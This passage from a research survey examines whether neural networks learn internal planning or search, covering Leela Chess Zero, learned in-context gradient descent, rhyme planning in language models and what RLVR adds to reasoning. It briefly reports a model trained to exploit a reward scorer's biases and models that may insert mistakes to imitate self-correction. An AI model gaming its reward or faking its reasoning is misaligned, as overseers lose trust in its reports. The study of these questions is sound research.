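Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in a single forward pass. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. This version learned to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier version of the program, whereas the Sokoban network learned directly from reward.

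Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, which lets a white rook give checkmate on another square. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. They wanted to know whether the network takes account of the third move when choosing the first.

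The network processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token, so the researchers could replace its activations for one square at a time. They took the replacements from a slightly altered position with a different best move. Replacing the activations for the square where the third move would end had a large effect, equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. As expected, replacing those for the altered square or for the square where the first move would end also had a large effect. The largest effect among the other 61 squares was equivalent to a reduction from 50% to about 37%.

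One part of the network's attention mechanism often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this connection to zero was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. Other parts follow the way a particular piece moves, and appear to help work out what the piece could do after the third move. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

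This shows look-ahead but not search, because look-ahead requires only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Altering the squares important to one line often led the network to choose the other. A network that searched would do this, but so would one that rated the two first moves separately and picked the higher-rated one. The chess evidence for comparison is therefore weaker than the Sokoban evidence, where researchers can see two routes compete and can stop the competition.

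Cruz also found signs that the network takes account of the fifth move, and fainter signs for the seventh (the player's own fourth), which seems to be close to its limit. How much the later moves matter depends heavily on the type of position. In the earlier study, too, the effects were stronger when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight sacrifice. This points more to a set of mechanisms suited to common tactics than to a single procedure that works equally well in every position.

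Many chess positions don't need look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that the weaker network could solve, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that even when Leela does look ahead, its learned preferences can override the result. A network can therefore contain a useful planning mechanism and still choose moves based on learned preferences instead.

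### What carries over to language models

The finding about learning carries over best to language models. The Adaptive Agents Team's agent used a transformer that attended to its earlier experience, much as a language model attends to earlier text. Its training also gave it repeated attempts at the same task and showed it the results. DeepSeek's R1-Zero started each answer without any memory of earlier attempts or their rewards, so its training did little to encourage learning how to improve across attempts. Training in long agent sessions, where a model can run a program, see it fail and try again, more closely resembles the game-playing agent's training.

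The Sokoban agent's search relies on a kind of recurrence that an ordinary language model lacks within a forward pass. The agent's hidden state goes back through the same layers, so a route left unfinished at one move keeps growing at the next. Six extra rounds of processing add 54 layers of computation. Short plans may not need recurrence, since Leela looks ahead without it, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also reports signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence. But a network without recurrence can't spend longer on the same hidden plan when a problem is hard. A language model has to write its plan down to do that, unless it has a looped design.

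Sokoban is also unusually easy to plan in. The same rules apply at every square, and the network is designed to apply the same weights everywhere, so once it has learned to extend a route by one square, it can do so anywhere on the board. No comparably simple rule exists for extending a mathematical proof or deciding what to change in a program. The four other networks that developed the same mechanism had the same design and played the same game, so they provide little evidence about whether search would appear in less regular environments.

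A larger network has more room for a hidden search, but the search is also harder to find. The Sokoban network is about a hundredth the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Several teams worked for years to explain the Sokoban network, and 21 of its 96 channels still had no clear meaning. Leela is roughly as large as that small GPT-2, and researchers have identified only parts of its look-ahead. If researchers found no search in a model thousands of times larger, that would be weak evidence that none exists.

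The starting point of training also matters. The Sokoban network began with random weights and could work out a route only in its hidden state, so training had to build the search there. A language model can already do a rough search in writing when reinforcement learning begins, so training puts much less pressure on it to develop a second search in its activations.

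## What optimisation has been found inside language models?

Researchers looking for optimisation inside language models have mostly studied very small transformers or single tasks in large ones. They have found learning algorithms that models acquired during training, and signs that some models choose a word before writing the words that lead up to it. Both also appear in models trained only to predict text.

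### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The clearest example comes from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences, without any reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, a hidden matrix turned each item into the next, apart from random noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorising one. The researchers suspected that the networks were estimating each matrix by gradient descent as the sequence went on.

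The idea is easier to follow with single numbers. Suppose each number in a sequence is a fixed multiple of the one before, and the network has seen 1, 2, 4. Call its estimate of the multiple Φ. The squared-error loss on the sequence so far is

$$L(\Phi)=\tfrac12(2-\Phi\cdot 1)^2+\tfrac12(4-\Phi\cdot 2)^2.$$

At Φ = 0 the slope of this loss is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 therefore raises Φ to 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the prediction for the next number is 2 × 4 = 8.

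An attention layer can get the same answer without ever calculating Φ. It takes the two earlier pairs, 1 followed by 2 and 2 followed by 4, and multiplies the first number of each pair by the current number, 4. This gives weights of 4 and 8. It then adds up the second numbers using those weights, which gives 4 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 40, and multiplies by 0.2 to get 8. In general, if the earlier pairs are $(x_i, y_i)$, the current item is $x$ and the learning rate is η, then

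$$\underbrace{\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x)}_{\text{attention}}\;=\;\underbrace{\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i\,x_i\Big)x}_{\text{gradient step, then prediction}}.$$

The two sides differ only in the order of multiplication. If the starting estimate is Φ₀ instead of zero, the layer uses the errors $y_i - \Phi_0 x_i$ in place of $y_i$ and adds the result to the original prediction. This example uses a learning rate chosen so that one step is enough. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predictions after the first three steps would be 4, 6 and 7.

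The equation shows only that suitable weights exist, but a single layer trained on next-item prediction learned weights of almost exactly this form. Its errors matched those of one well-tuned gradient step. For deeper networks, von Oswald and colleagues proposed a related method in which most layers rescale the data so that a final gradient step comes close to the best solution. Ordinary transformers with three and seven layers improved over a sequence almost exactly as three and seven steps of this method would, respectively. Their first layer had learned to join each item to the one before it, giving the later layers the pairs they need.

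The networks also made an informative mistake. When the researchers gave them separate examples, each an input and its label, the networks paired each label with its own input and also with the next, unrelated one. Their predictions got worse at first and then improved. The predictions of a conventional fitting procedure given the same wrong pairs changed in much the same way.

This is good evidence of a learned learning algorithm, and it undermines the claim that gradient descent could almost never build an optimiser inside a network. But attention is already very close to a gradient step, so training had little to add. Training would have to build more of a planner that proposes actions and predicts their results, because nothing in the architecture is as close to one.

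There are also reasons to doubt that large language models learn in this way. The exact equivalence needs a simplified form of attention, whereas ordinary attention converts its weights into proportions that add up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues did find that most of their trained layers with ordinary attention behaved almost like the simplified kind when the items had enough dimensions. For the deeper networks, much of the evidence is that their performance matches that of the proposed algorithm, but different algorithms can perform equally well. The data were sequences of numerical vectors, without the layered structure of language, and von Oswald and colleagues say that more work is needed outside this controlled setting.

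Even simple transformers don't always learn gradient descent. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer network with simplified attention will learn it under a certain condition, but will generally do something else if that condition isn't met. Another candidate for real language models is the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier passage similar to the current one and predicts whatever came next. In von Oswald and colleagues' tasks, such matching worked much less well than fitting a rule as the number of dimensions grew. It may work well on ordinary text, which repeats itself far more than their sequences did.

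The objective is also narrow. The inner process adjusts an estimate to reduce prediction error on the sequence so far, which is close to what the base optimiser rewards. Its objective doesn't cover anything that happens outside the sequence.

### Learning from reward without reinforcement learning

Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, can learn from rewards described in its prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for the algorithm behind this ability. According to the paper, the model was trained only to predict the next token, so any such algorithm would have been learned from text.

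They were looking for the temporal-difference error, a measure of surprise that many reinforcement-learning algorithms use. If an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, the error is

$$\delta = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

where *Q* is the agent's estimate of an action's long-term value and γ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent values going left at 2. It goes left and gets no reward, but arrives somewhere with an action worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and the agent raises its estimate for going left by some fraction of that. Over many attempts, a reward at the end of a sequence comes to influence the first choice.

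To find this signal, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then checked which features rose and fell with the error in a standard algorithm called Q-learning.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again for a reward. It repeated this for 30 episodes, the first seven of which used random choices to help it explore. Llama often learned the best strategy, while a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than a similar algorithm that considered only immediate rewards. The feature that best matched the temporal-difference error had a correlation of 0.58 with it. When the researchers switched this feature off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less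 like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least correlated with the error didn't have this effect.

In the second task, Llama was shown a Q-learning agent navigating a five-by-five grid and had to predict its moves. It predicted the same moves better with the real rewards in the prompt than with random ones, so it was doing more than continuing a pattern of moves. Switching off four features that tracked the error made its predictions much worse, while switching off unrelated features in the same layers made little difference.

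The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of words in three tightly connected groups and predicted each next word. Temporal-difference learning can also estimate which places an agent is likely to visit later, and one of Llama's features had a correlation of 0.60 with the corresponding temporal-difference error. The correlation for a simpler measure of surprise, based on how often one word had followed another, was only 0.18. Switching off the temporal-difference feature reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and distorted the model's internal map of the groups.

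The interventions are more convincing than the correlations, because the researchers picked the best match from many features and a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation. They also trained separate autoencoders for each task and didn't trace the circuit that computes the error. Still, Llama seems to use something like temporal-difference learning, which makes it harder to credit reinforcement learning with introducing learning algorithms into language models. Q-learning updates its estimates from observed outcomes and doesn't need to simulate alternatives, so this isn't evidence of planning. In the two-step task, the goal of earning points also came from the prompt.

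### Choosing the rhyme first

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model concerns poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximation of the model from 30 million features that was easier to interpret, used it to trace how features affected one another, and tested the results by changing features in Claude itself.

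Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the last word to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude ended the line with "a powerful habit" and changed the words before it to fit. They could also make the line end with "green" by adding a feature from another poem, but only by making the change at the line break.

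The planned word affected the rest of the line too. The "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable before "a starving rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

Claude therefore represents two candidates and writes towards one of them. It is less clear whether Claude evaluates them by working out where each would lead. "Rabbit" might be selected simply because the first line mentions a carrot. The experiments don't show a fuller search, in which Claude would sketch a line for each word and choose the word with the better line.

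Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, so they may have missed some plans. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its assistants, but the study examined only the finished model, so it can't show which stage of training produced the planning.

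### How common is it, and how far ahead?

Later studies looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on the carrot line. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". To count as planning, a feature had to represent a future word, and suppressing it had to remove that word and change the words leading up to it. The study found no sign of a plan in Gemma, where the features for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote the word.

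The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, the program had to calculate a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, which has the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Just before opening the first bracket, the model already represented the 2 it would write later. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model abandoned the formula and wrote a different, incorrect program. It improvised in similar tasks, and sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

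*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant".

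Of the five Qwen-3 models whose circuits were traced, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" before "accountant". The two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made the correct article less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had got it wrong. The models used a similar mechanism to choose between "is" and "are" before a number they had yet to write. This is stronger evidence of planning, because "an accountant" might effectively be one unit, which is less plausible for a verb and the number after it.

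The results for rhyming were different. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final rhyme in the larger models, so there was forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from the altered second lines and had the model supply it while they continued to steer towards the new rhyme. The model supplied that word about as often after the original wording as after the altered wording, so the words in between had done little to prepare for the new rhyme. Near the end of the second line, the model mostly got the sound it needed from the first line.

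Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, report a similar result for larger models. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line and made almost no use of the information at the line break, so the probe results alone would have been misleading.

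*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these findings. It tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and called this sort of planning universal. In every model, adding a suitable pattern to the activations at the end of the first line could change the rhyme. In one example, the added pattern changed Gemma2 9B's output from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

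Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. In most of the models, changing the activations worked well only at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme. Changing them there is rather like giving the model a different first line. It shows that the model uses the rhyme later, but not that it has already selected a rhyming word.

Maar and colleagues' other test is better evidence. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model complete the rest. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have favoured that rhyme. But this could happen even if the model prepared for the rhyme only in the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, the parts of the attention mechanism that carry the rhyme forward have their main effect near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also occasionally found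 features in Qwen-3 14B that prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

Most of these models seem to prepare for a rhyme at most a few words ahead, while a few carry some form of plan from the line break. Even those plans are short, since the rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens later on average. In ordinary text, their probes became steadily worse at predicting later tokens, and by eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token was. These results don't rule out vaguer plans, such as the topic of the next paragraph, but they don't support the idea that models work out long passages in advance.

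### Is any of this a general planner?

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 has piecemeal planning abilities, which it learns separately when they are common or useful enough. It uses different mechanisms to choose "an" and to complete a couplet, whereas a general planner should use much the same mechanisms for different problems. Maar and colleagues likewise found that Gemma2 9B uses different attention components for rhyming and for answering questions.

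Some language models have some of the parts that a planner would need. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes language models trained on worked examples of planning problems, without reinforcement learning. A simple probe could predict from their activations whether an action was allowed in the current situation. This information would help a model search for a plan, but a model could also use it to avoid disallowed actions while following a learned routine.

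The most general mechanism found so far is a kind of shared memory, described in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The paper introduces a technique that estimates how much an activation raises the chance of the model producing each word, now or later, averaged over many contexts. In the middle layers of Claude models, the technique reveals a small, changing set of unspoken concepts that many other parts of the network can use. When these representations were suppressed, a model could still write fluently but was worse at more complex internal reasoning. An optimiser could use such a memory to hold candidate plans and intermediate results, but a model could also use it to combine facts without comparing any plans.

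The same technique offers some evidence about objectives. In a model trained to exploit the biases of a system that scores answers, the unspoken concepts included "reward" and "bias". In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared internally. Removing these concepts largely reversed the improvement.

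So a model can represent a standard that affects its behaviour, which is closer to a stored goal than anything in the rhyming studies. But these experiments don't show the model using that standard to score options in a search, so the standard may not be a mesa-objective. The concept "honest" could instead work as a cue, much as the letter "A" did for the agent on Hanna and Corrado's grid.

None of these studies found a general planner that uses search to pursue an objective of its own. The Sokoban network is still a better example of learned search than these language models, although its planner works for only one game. But most of the detailed work on planning used models far smaller than the best current ones, so it is weak evidence about models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

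Comparisons of models before and after further training are limited. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B already planned in programming tasks, but less effectively than the instruction-tuned version. Maar and colleagues also found stronger planning in instruction-tuned models. The Anthropic paper reports that after further training, the unspoken concepts began to reflect the assistant's own reactions, such as concern about safety while it was still reading a request. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLVR, and instruction tuning can include several kinds of training.

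Hanna and Ameisen suggest why reinforcement learning might increase planning. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from the text. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and has to continue from its mistake, so preparing for later words matters more. They didn't test this. A direct test would repeat the interventions on one model just before and just after RLVR, using problems where the right first step depends on something much further ahead than a rhyme.

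## What does reinforcement learning add to a language model's reasoning?

Most of the evidence about what RLVR adds comes from comparing models' answers before and after training, because studies of language models' internals haven't isolated its effect. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to reason in ways it couldn't before or makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

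### What R1-Zero started with

R1-Zero is a good test case because DeepSeek trained it from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek suspected that human worked examples would limit what the model explored. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trained model scored 77.9% on AIME, or 86.7% with a majority vote among several answers. On MATH, a collection of problems in five grades of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest grade rose from about 55% to 90% during training. The three easiest grades reached 90% or more early in training and stayed there.

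*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that counts of ten words suggesting reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong", rose five- to sevenfold during training. The answers grew much longer too, so length may explain part of the rise. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

Guo and colleagues write that the model developed these strategies by itself when given the right incentives, but its base model had already been trained on many examples of reasoning. The pretraining text contained a lot of maths and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* itself suggests that this exposure let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve the good ones.

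Other base models also reflect on their work without reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled a base model 2,048 times on each of the hardest AIME questions. The correct solutions they picked out tended to be long, and in them the model reconsidered its own steps. R1-Zero therefore shows that rewarding final answers can make checking and backtracking much more common, but not that the reward introduced them.

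### Search written out as text

The 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad included a "windmill" problem, in which a line turns around one point in a set until it touches another, which becomes the new pivot, and the process repeats forever. Contestants had to decide whether some starting line would use every point as a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and begins with a line that splits the points roughly in half. Only a handful of the roughly 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that did not work, while those who succeeded experimented with the geometry first.

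Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, use this problem to explain what a language model misses when it learns from published solutions. The choice of starting line makes sense only to someone who already knows how the proof ends, and the published proof leaves out the experiments that led there. Human writing does contain some failed attempts, but Xiang and colleagues point out that for hard problems like this one there is little discussion of why the obvious approaches fail. They call the missing process Meta Chain-of-Thought, and represent it as

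$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1,\dots,s_n,a),$$

where *q* is the question, each *z* is an exploratory thought, and the steps *s* and answer *a* make up the polished solution. A model trained only on the last part has to produce the first step of a proof without having explored.

On this account, a reasoning model's chain of thought amounts to a search written out as text. Xiang and colleagues compared reasoning by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with text generated from tree searches. Both kinds of text jumped back to earlier points and repeated similar steps. An early R1 model checked itself more often, and a Gemini model tended to abandon a whole attempt and start again. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on a few examples, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it trained o1.

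Stream of Search, a small experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, gives clearer evidence because the search methods were known. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the model learned to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, from written records of searches by conventional programs. Reinforcement learning then made it more accurate, with fewer arithmetic mistakes and less searching per problem, but its overall success rate was still only about the same as the programs'. On problems that none of the programs could solve, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from about 1% to as much as 4%. This counts as learned search, but the model copied the basic method from the programs. Xiang and colleagues found only weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces new methods.

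They also argue that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model too little incentive to explore. In their view, a hard problem is like an unfamiliar task in RL², because the model has to try answers to find out which will be accepted. Gehring and colleagues tested something close to this with programming problems. Their model could submit several programs and receive the results of public tests, but it earned reward only if its last program passed a set of hidden tests. This training raised the share of test problems that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved from 27.5% to 40.1%, while supervised training on examples brought no improvement.

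A model trained with one attempt per problem did worse than the original model, while one trained with three attempts did better, when all of them could draw many samples. So reinforcement learning seems more likely to teach exploration when exploring increases the reward.

In the same experiment, the researchers also gave the trained models test results from unrelated problems in place of the real ones. The models still improved with extra attempts, though less than with real results. Some of the gain must therefore have come from trying again, without learning anything from the previous failure.

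### Counting what the base model can already do

The usual way to compare a base model with its trained successor is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will probably fail if tested once, but it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises its single-attempt success rate to 80%, that is a useful improvement, but it would be misleading to say that the model couldn't solve the problem before.

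Yue and colleagues compared base models from several families, with up to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They tested them on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only one or a few attempts per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, average single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

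An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen at once.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt on problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Success per attempt on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better at problem A, but it has stopped trying the unusual approach that occasionally solved problem B.

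Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On the AIME, nearly every problem that a trained model could solve was one its base model could also solve, and training increased the number of problems that the model never answered correctly. They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and these solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. Sampling the trained model more randomly, to restore some variety, still left it solving fewer problems than the base model. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave much the same result. But training on reasoning written by a stronger model widened the range of problems that the smaller model could solve.

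Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some correct answers. They were able to judge six very hard AIME problems that the base model had solved, and five had at least one sound solution. The sample is small, but the programming results agree with it, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

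This is strong evidence about the training runs Yue and colleagues examined, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because those runs were small. For example, one of the programming models was trained for 832 steps, while R1-Zero was trained for 10,400. They leave open whether models trained for much longer would overtake the base model, and suggest that longer interaction with an environment might help.

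### Twenty steps in a row

One reply is that the training was too short. Work on prolonged reinforcement learning, including a method called ProRL, reports that long, carefully controlled training can increase the number of problems a model can solve. Another reply concerns how skills combine.

Reinforcement learning could let a model solve problems that were practically out of reach, without adding any new kind of step, by making it more reliable at the steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, with no chance to correct a mistake. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If reinforcement learning raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed on about 36% of attempts.

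Training couldn't start with that problem, because a group of 16 answers would almost never contain a correct one. But on a similar problem with five steps, the base model would succeed 3% of the time, so about 40% of groups would contain at least one correct answer. The model could become reliable on short problems and then use the same steps on longer ones. This fits Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that a model trained on easier puzzles could solve much harder ones.

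Whether this counts as creating an ability depends on whether the ability is the individual step or the whole solution. The useful comparison is with what the base model could do in a realistic number of attempts, because it gives any text some tiny probability and so could eventually write anything the trained model writes. By that standard, reinforcement learning can create abilities, but Yue and colleagues' results suggest that the usual short training on mathematics problems mostly hasn't.

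The newest results also show no sign that ordinary RLVR widens the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained versions of five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, a smaller decline than Yue and colleagues reported.

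Cai and colleagues attribute the shortcomings of this training to problems at the edge of a model's ability. The model has the most to learn from these problems, but it learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of RLVR. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer.

To get around this, Cai and colleagues first gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find which it could barely solve and which it couldn't solve at all. They then picked 20 problems near those limits, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and went back to ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models.

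So a trained model can solve problems well beyond those its base model can solve in practice. But some of the ideas came from the teacher's solutions, and the teacher was specifically prompted to self-reflect and try several approaches. The result is consistent with the idea that something else introduces a way of reasoning, and reinforcement learning makes it reliable and extends it to more problems.

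### Changing the weights at random

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, a much cruder method might do the same. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a pretrained model, added random noise to each copy's weights, tested the copies on some training problems, and kept the best 50. These 50 copies then voted on the answer to each new problem.

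On models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this method mostly matched or beat two standard reinforcement-learning methods that used the same amount of training computation. The tasks included mathematics, programming, chemistry and story writing. Useful changes were extremely rare near the weights of small models, but so common near those of larger models that random guessing worked.

Random noise seems unlikely to assemble a search algorithm in a model that lacks one. If researchers try 5,000 changes and keep the best 50, they select one in a hundred, which is about 6.6 bits of selection in the terms of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model. The noise more likely shifts the balance among abilities the model already has from pretraining. A small experiment by Gan and Isola supports this. They trained a network to continue several kinds of curve, including straight lines, waves and sawtooths.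 Small random changes then made it favour one kind of continuation over another, but only after varied pretraining.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven, because the altered copies' answers came from a vote among 50 of them, while some of the reinforcement-learning results came from a single answer. Gan and Isola also say that part of the improvement came from better formatting. Most of the altered models were specialists, so a change that helped with one task often hurt performance on others. Their results therefore explain how scores on a particular benchmark can rise without any new reasoning ability. They are weak evidence about much longer training on many kinds of task, where a random change would have to help with everything at once.

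### Planning, or only its format

A model can also learn to write as if it were planning. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to train a small language model (2 billion parameters) to predict the results of a plan before acting on it. They first trained it on examples containing such predictions, then used reinforcement learning. The model learned to write plausible predictions before each action, but they were often wrong or misleading. The researchers call this the "format-capability gap".

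They had more success when they started earlier. Before the later training stages, they gave the model a large number of records of agents at work, and inserted summaries of what would happen next. This was closer to pretraining, and it gave the model practice at prediction as well as at the format. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model earned extra reward when events it had predicted actually happened, and when its stated confidence *c* matched the outcome. The confidence part of the reward was

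$$I-(c-I)^2,$$

where *I* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A model that was 90% confident and failed would receive −0.81, while one that was 50% confident and failed would receive −0.25. Bluffing was therefore expensive. The resulting model did better on mathematics and web-search tasks than models trained in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the later stages of training are good at drawing out existing abilities but poor at adding new ones. Their final model has one important part of a planner, an evaluator that estimates whether a plan will work. But the evaluator usually assesses only the plan the model is about to follow, and they don't claim that it compares alternatives, so what they describe doesn't meet the definition of search in earlier sections.

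*Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) uses tasks that require a model to compare options. In one, the model plans a delivery route one stop at a time. Almost any order of stops is allowed, but few are short, and an early choice that looks sensible can make the whole route long. Adding stops makes the problem harder, but a program can still measure any finished route almost instantly.

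They also prove a limit on what any reasoner can achieve in such tasks. If the best solution could be any of *N* equally likely candidates, and the reasoner has gained *B* bits of information about which one it is, then

$$\text{chance of success}\le\frac{B+1}{\log_2 N}.$$

To succeed half the time, a reasoner needs at least 9 bits of information when there are a million candidates and at least 19 when there are a trillion. As the number of candidates grows, a model must either search for longer or learn more from each attempt.

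Training on these tasks improved the models' step-by-step choices, but much of the search during training took place outside the model. For smaller problems, a conventional solver worked out the best result reachable from each possible next step, and the model learned to prefer the better steps. For larger problems, a separate program explored many of the model's partial solutions, and the model learned to imitate the best complete solution. A model trained this way might learn to compare options itself, or it might learn which steps tend to work and so need less search. Astorga and colleagues describe the benefit partly as giving models reusable heuristics, which is closer to the second possibility.

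### Reasoning text that does no work

Looking ahead in writing didn't help Zhang and colleagues' first model, and the checks and corrections that other models write seem equally unhelpful. Xiang and colleagues gave several models current in 2024, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, mathematics problems with increasingly elaborate instructions. With ordinary prompts, the models acknowledged a mistake or expressed doubt in fewer than 0.5% of solutions. When instructed to backtrack and verify its work, the largest Llama model did so in about a quarter of its solutions.

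Accuracy didn't rise to match. On the easiest problems, the most demanding prompt often more than doubled the length of the answers but left accuracy unchanged. Solutions in which a model corrected itself were also more likely to end in a wrong answer. That result is ambiguous, because harder problems cause both more corrections and more errors. But Xiang and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating a style, and may even have made mistakes on purpose to have something to correct.

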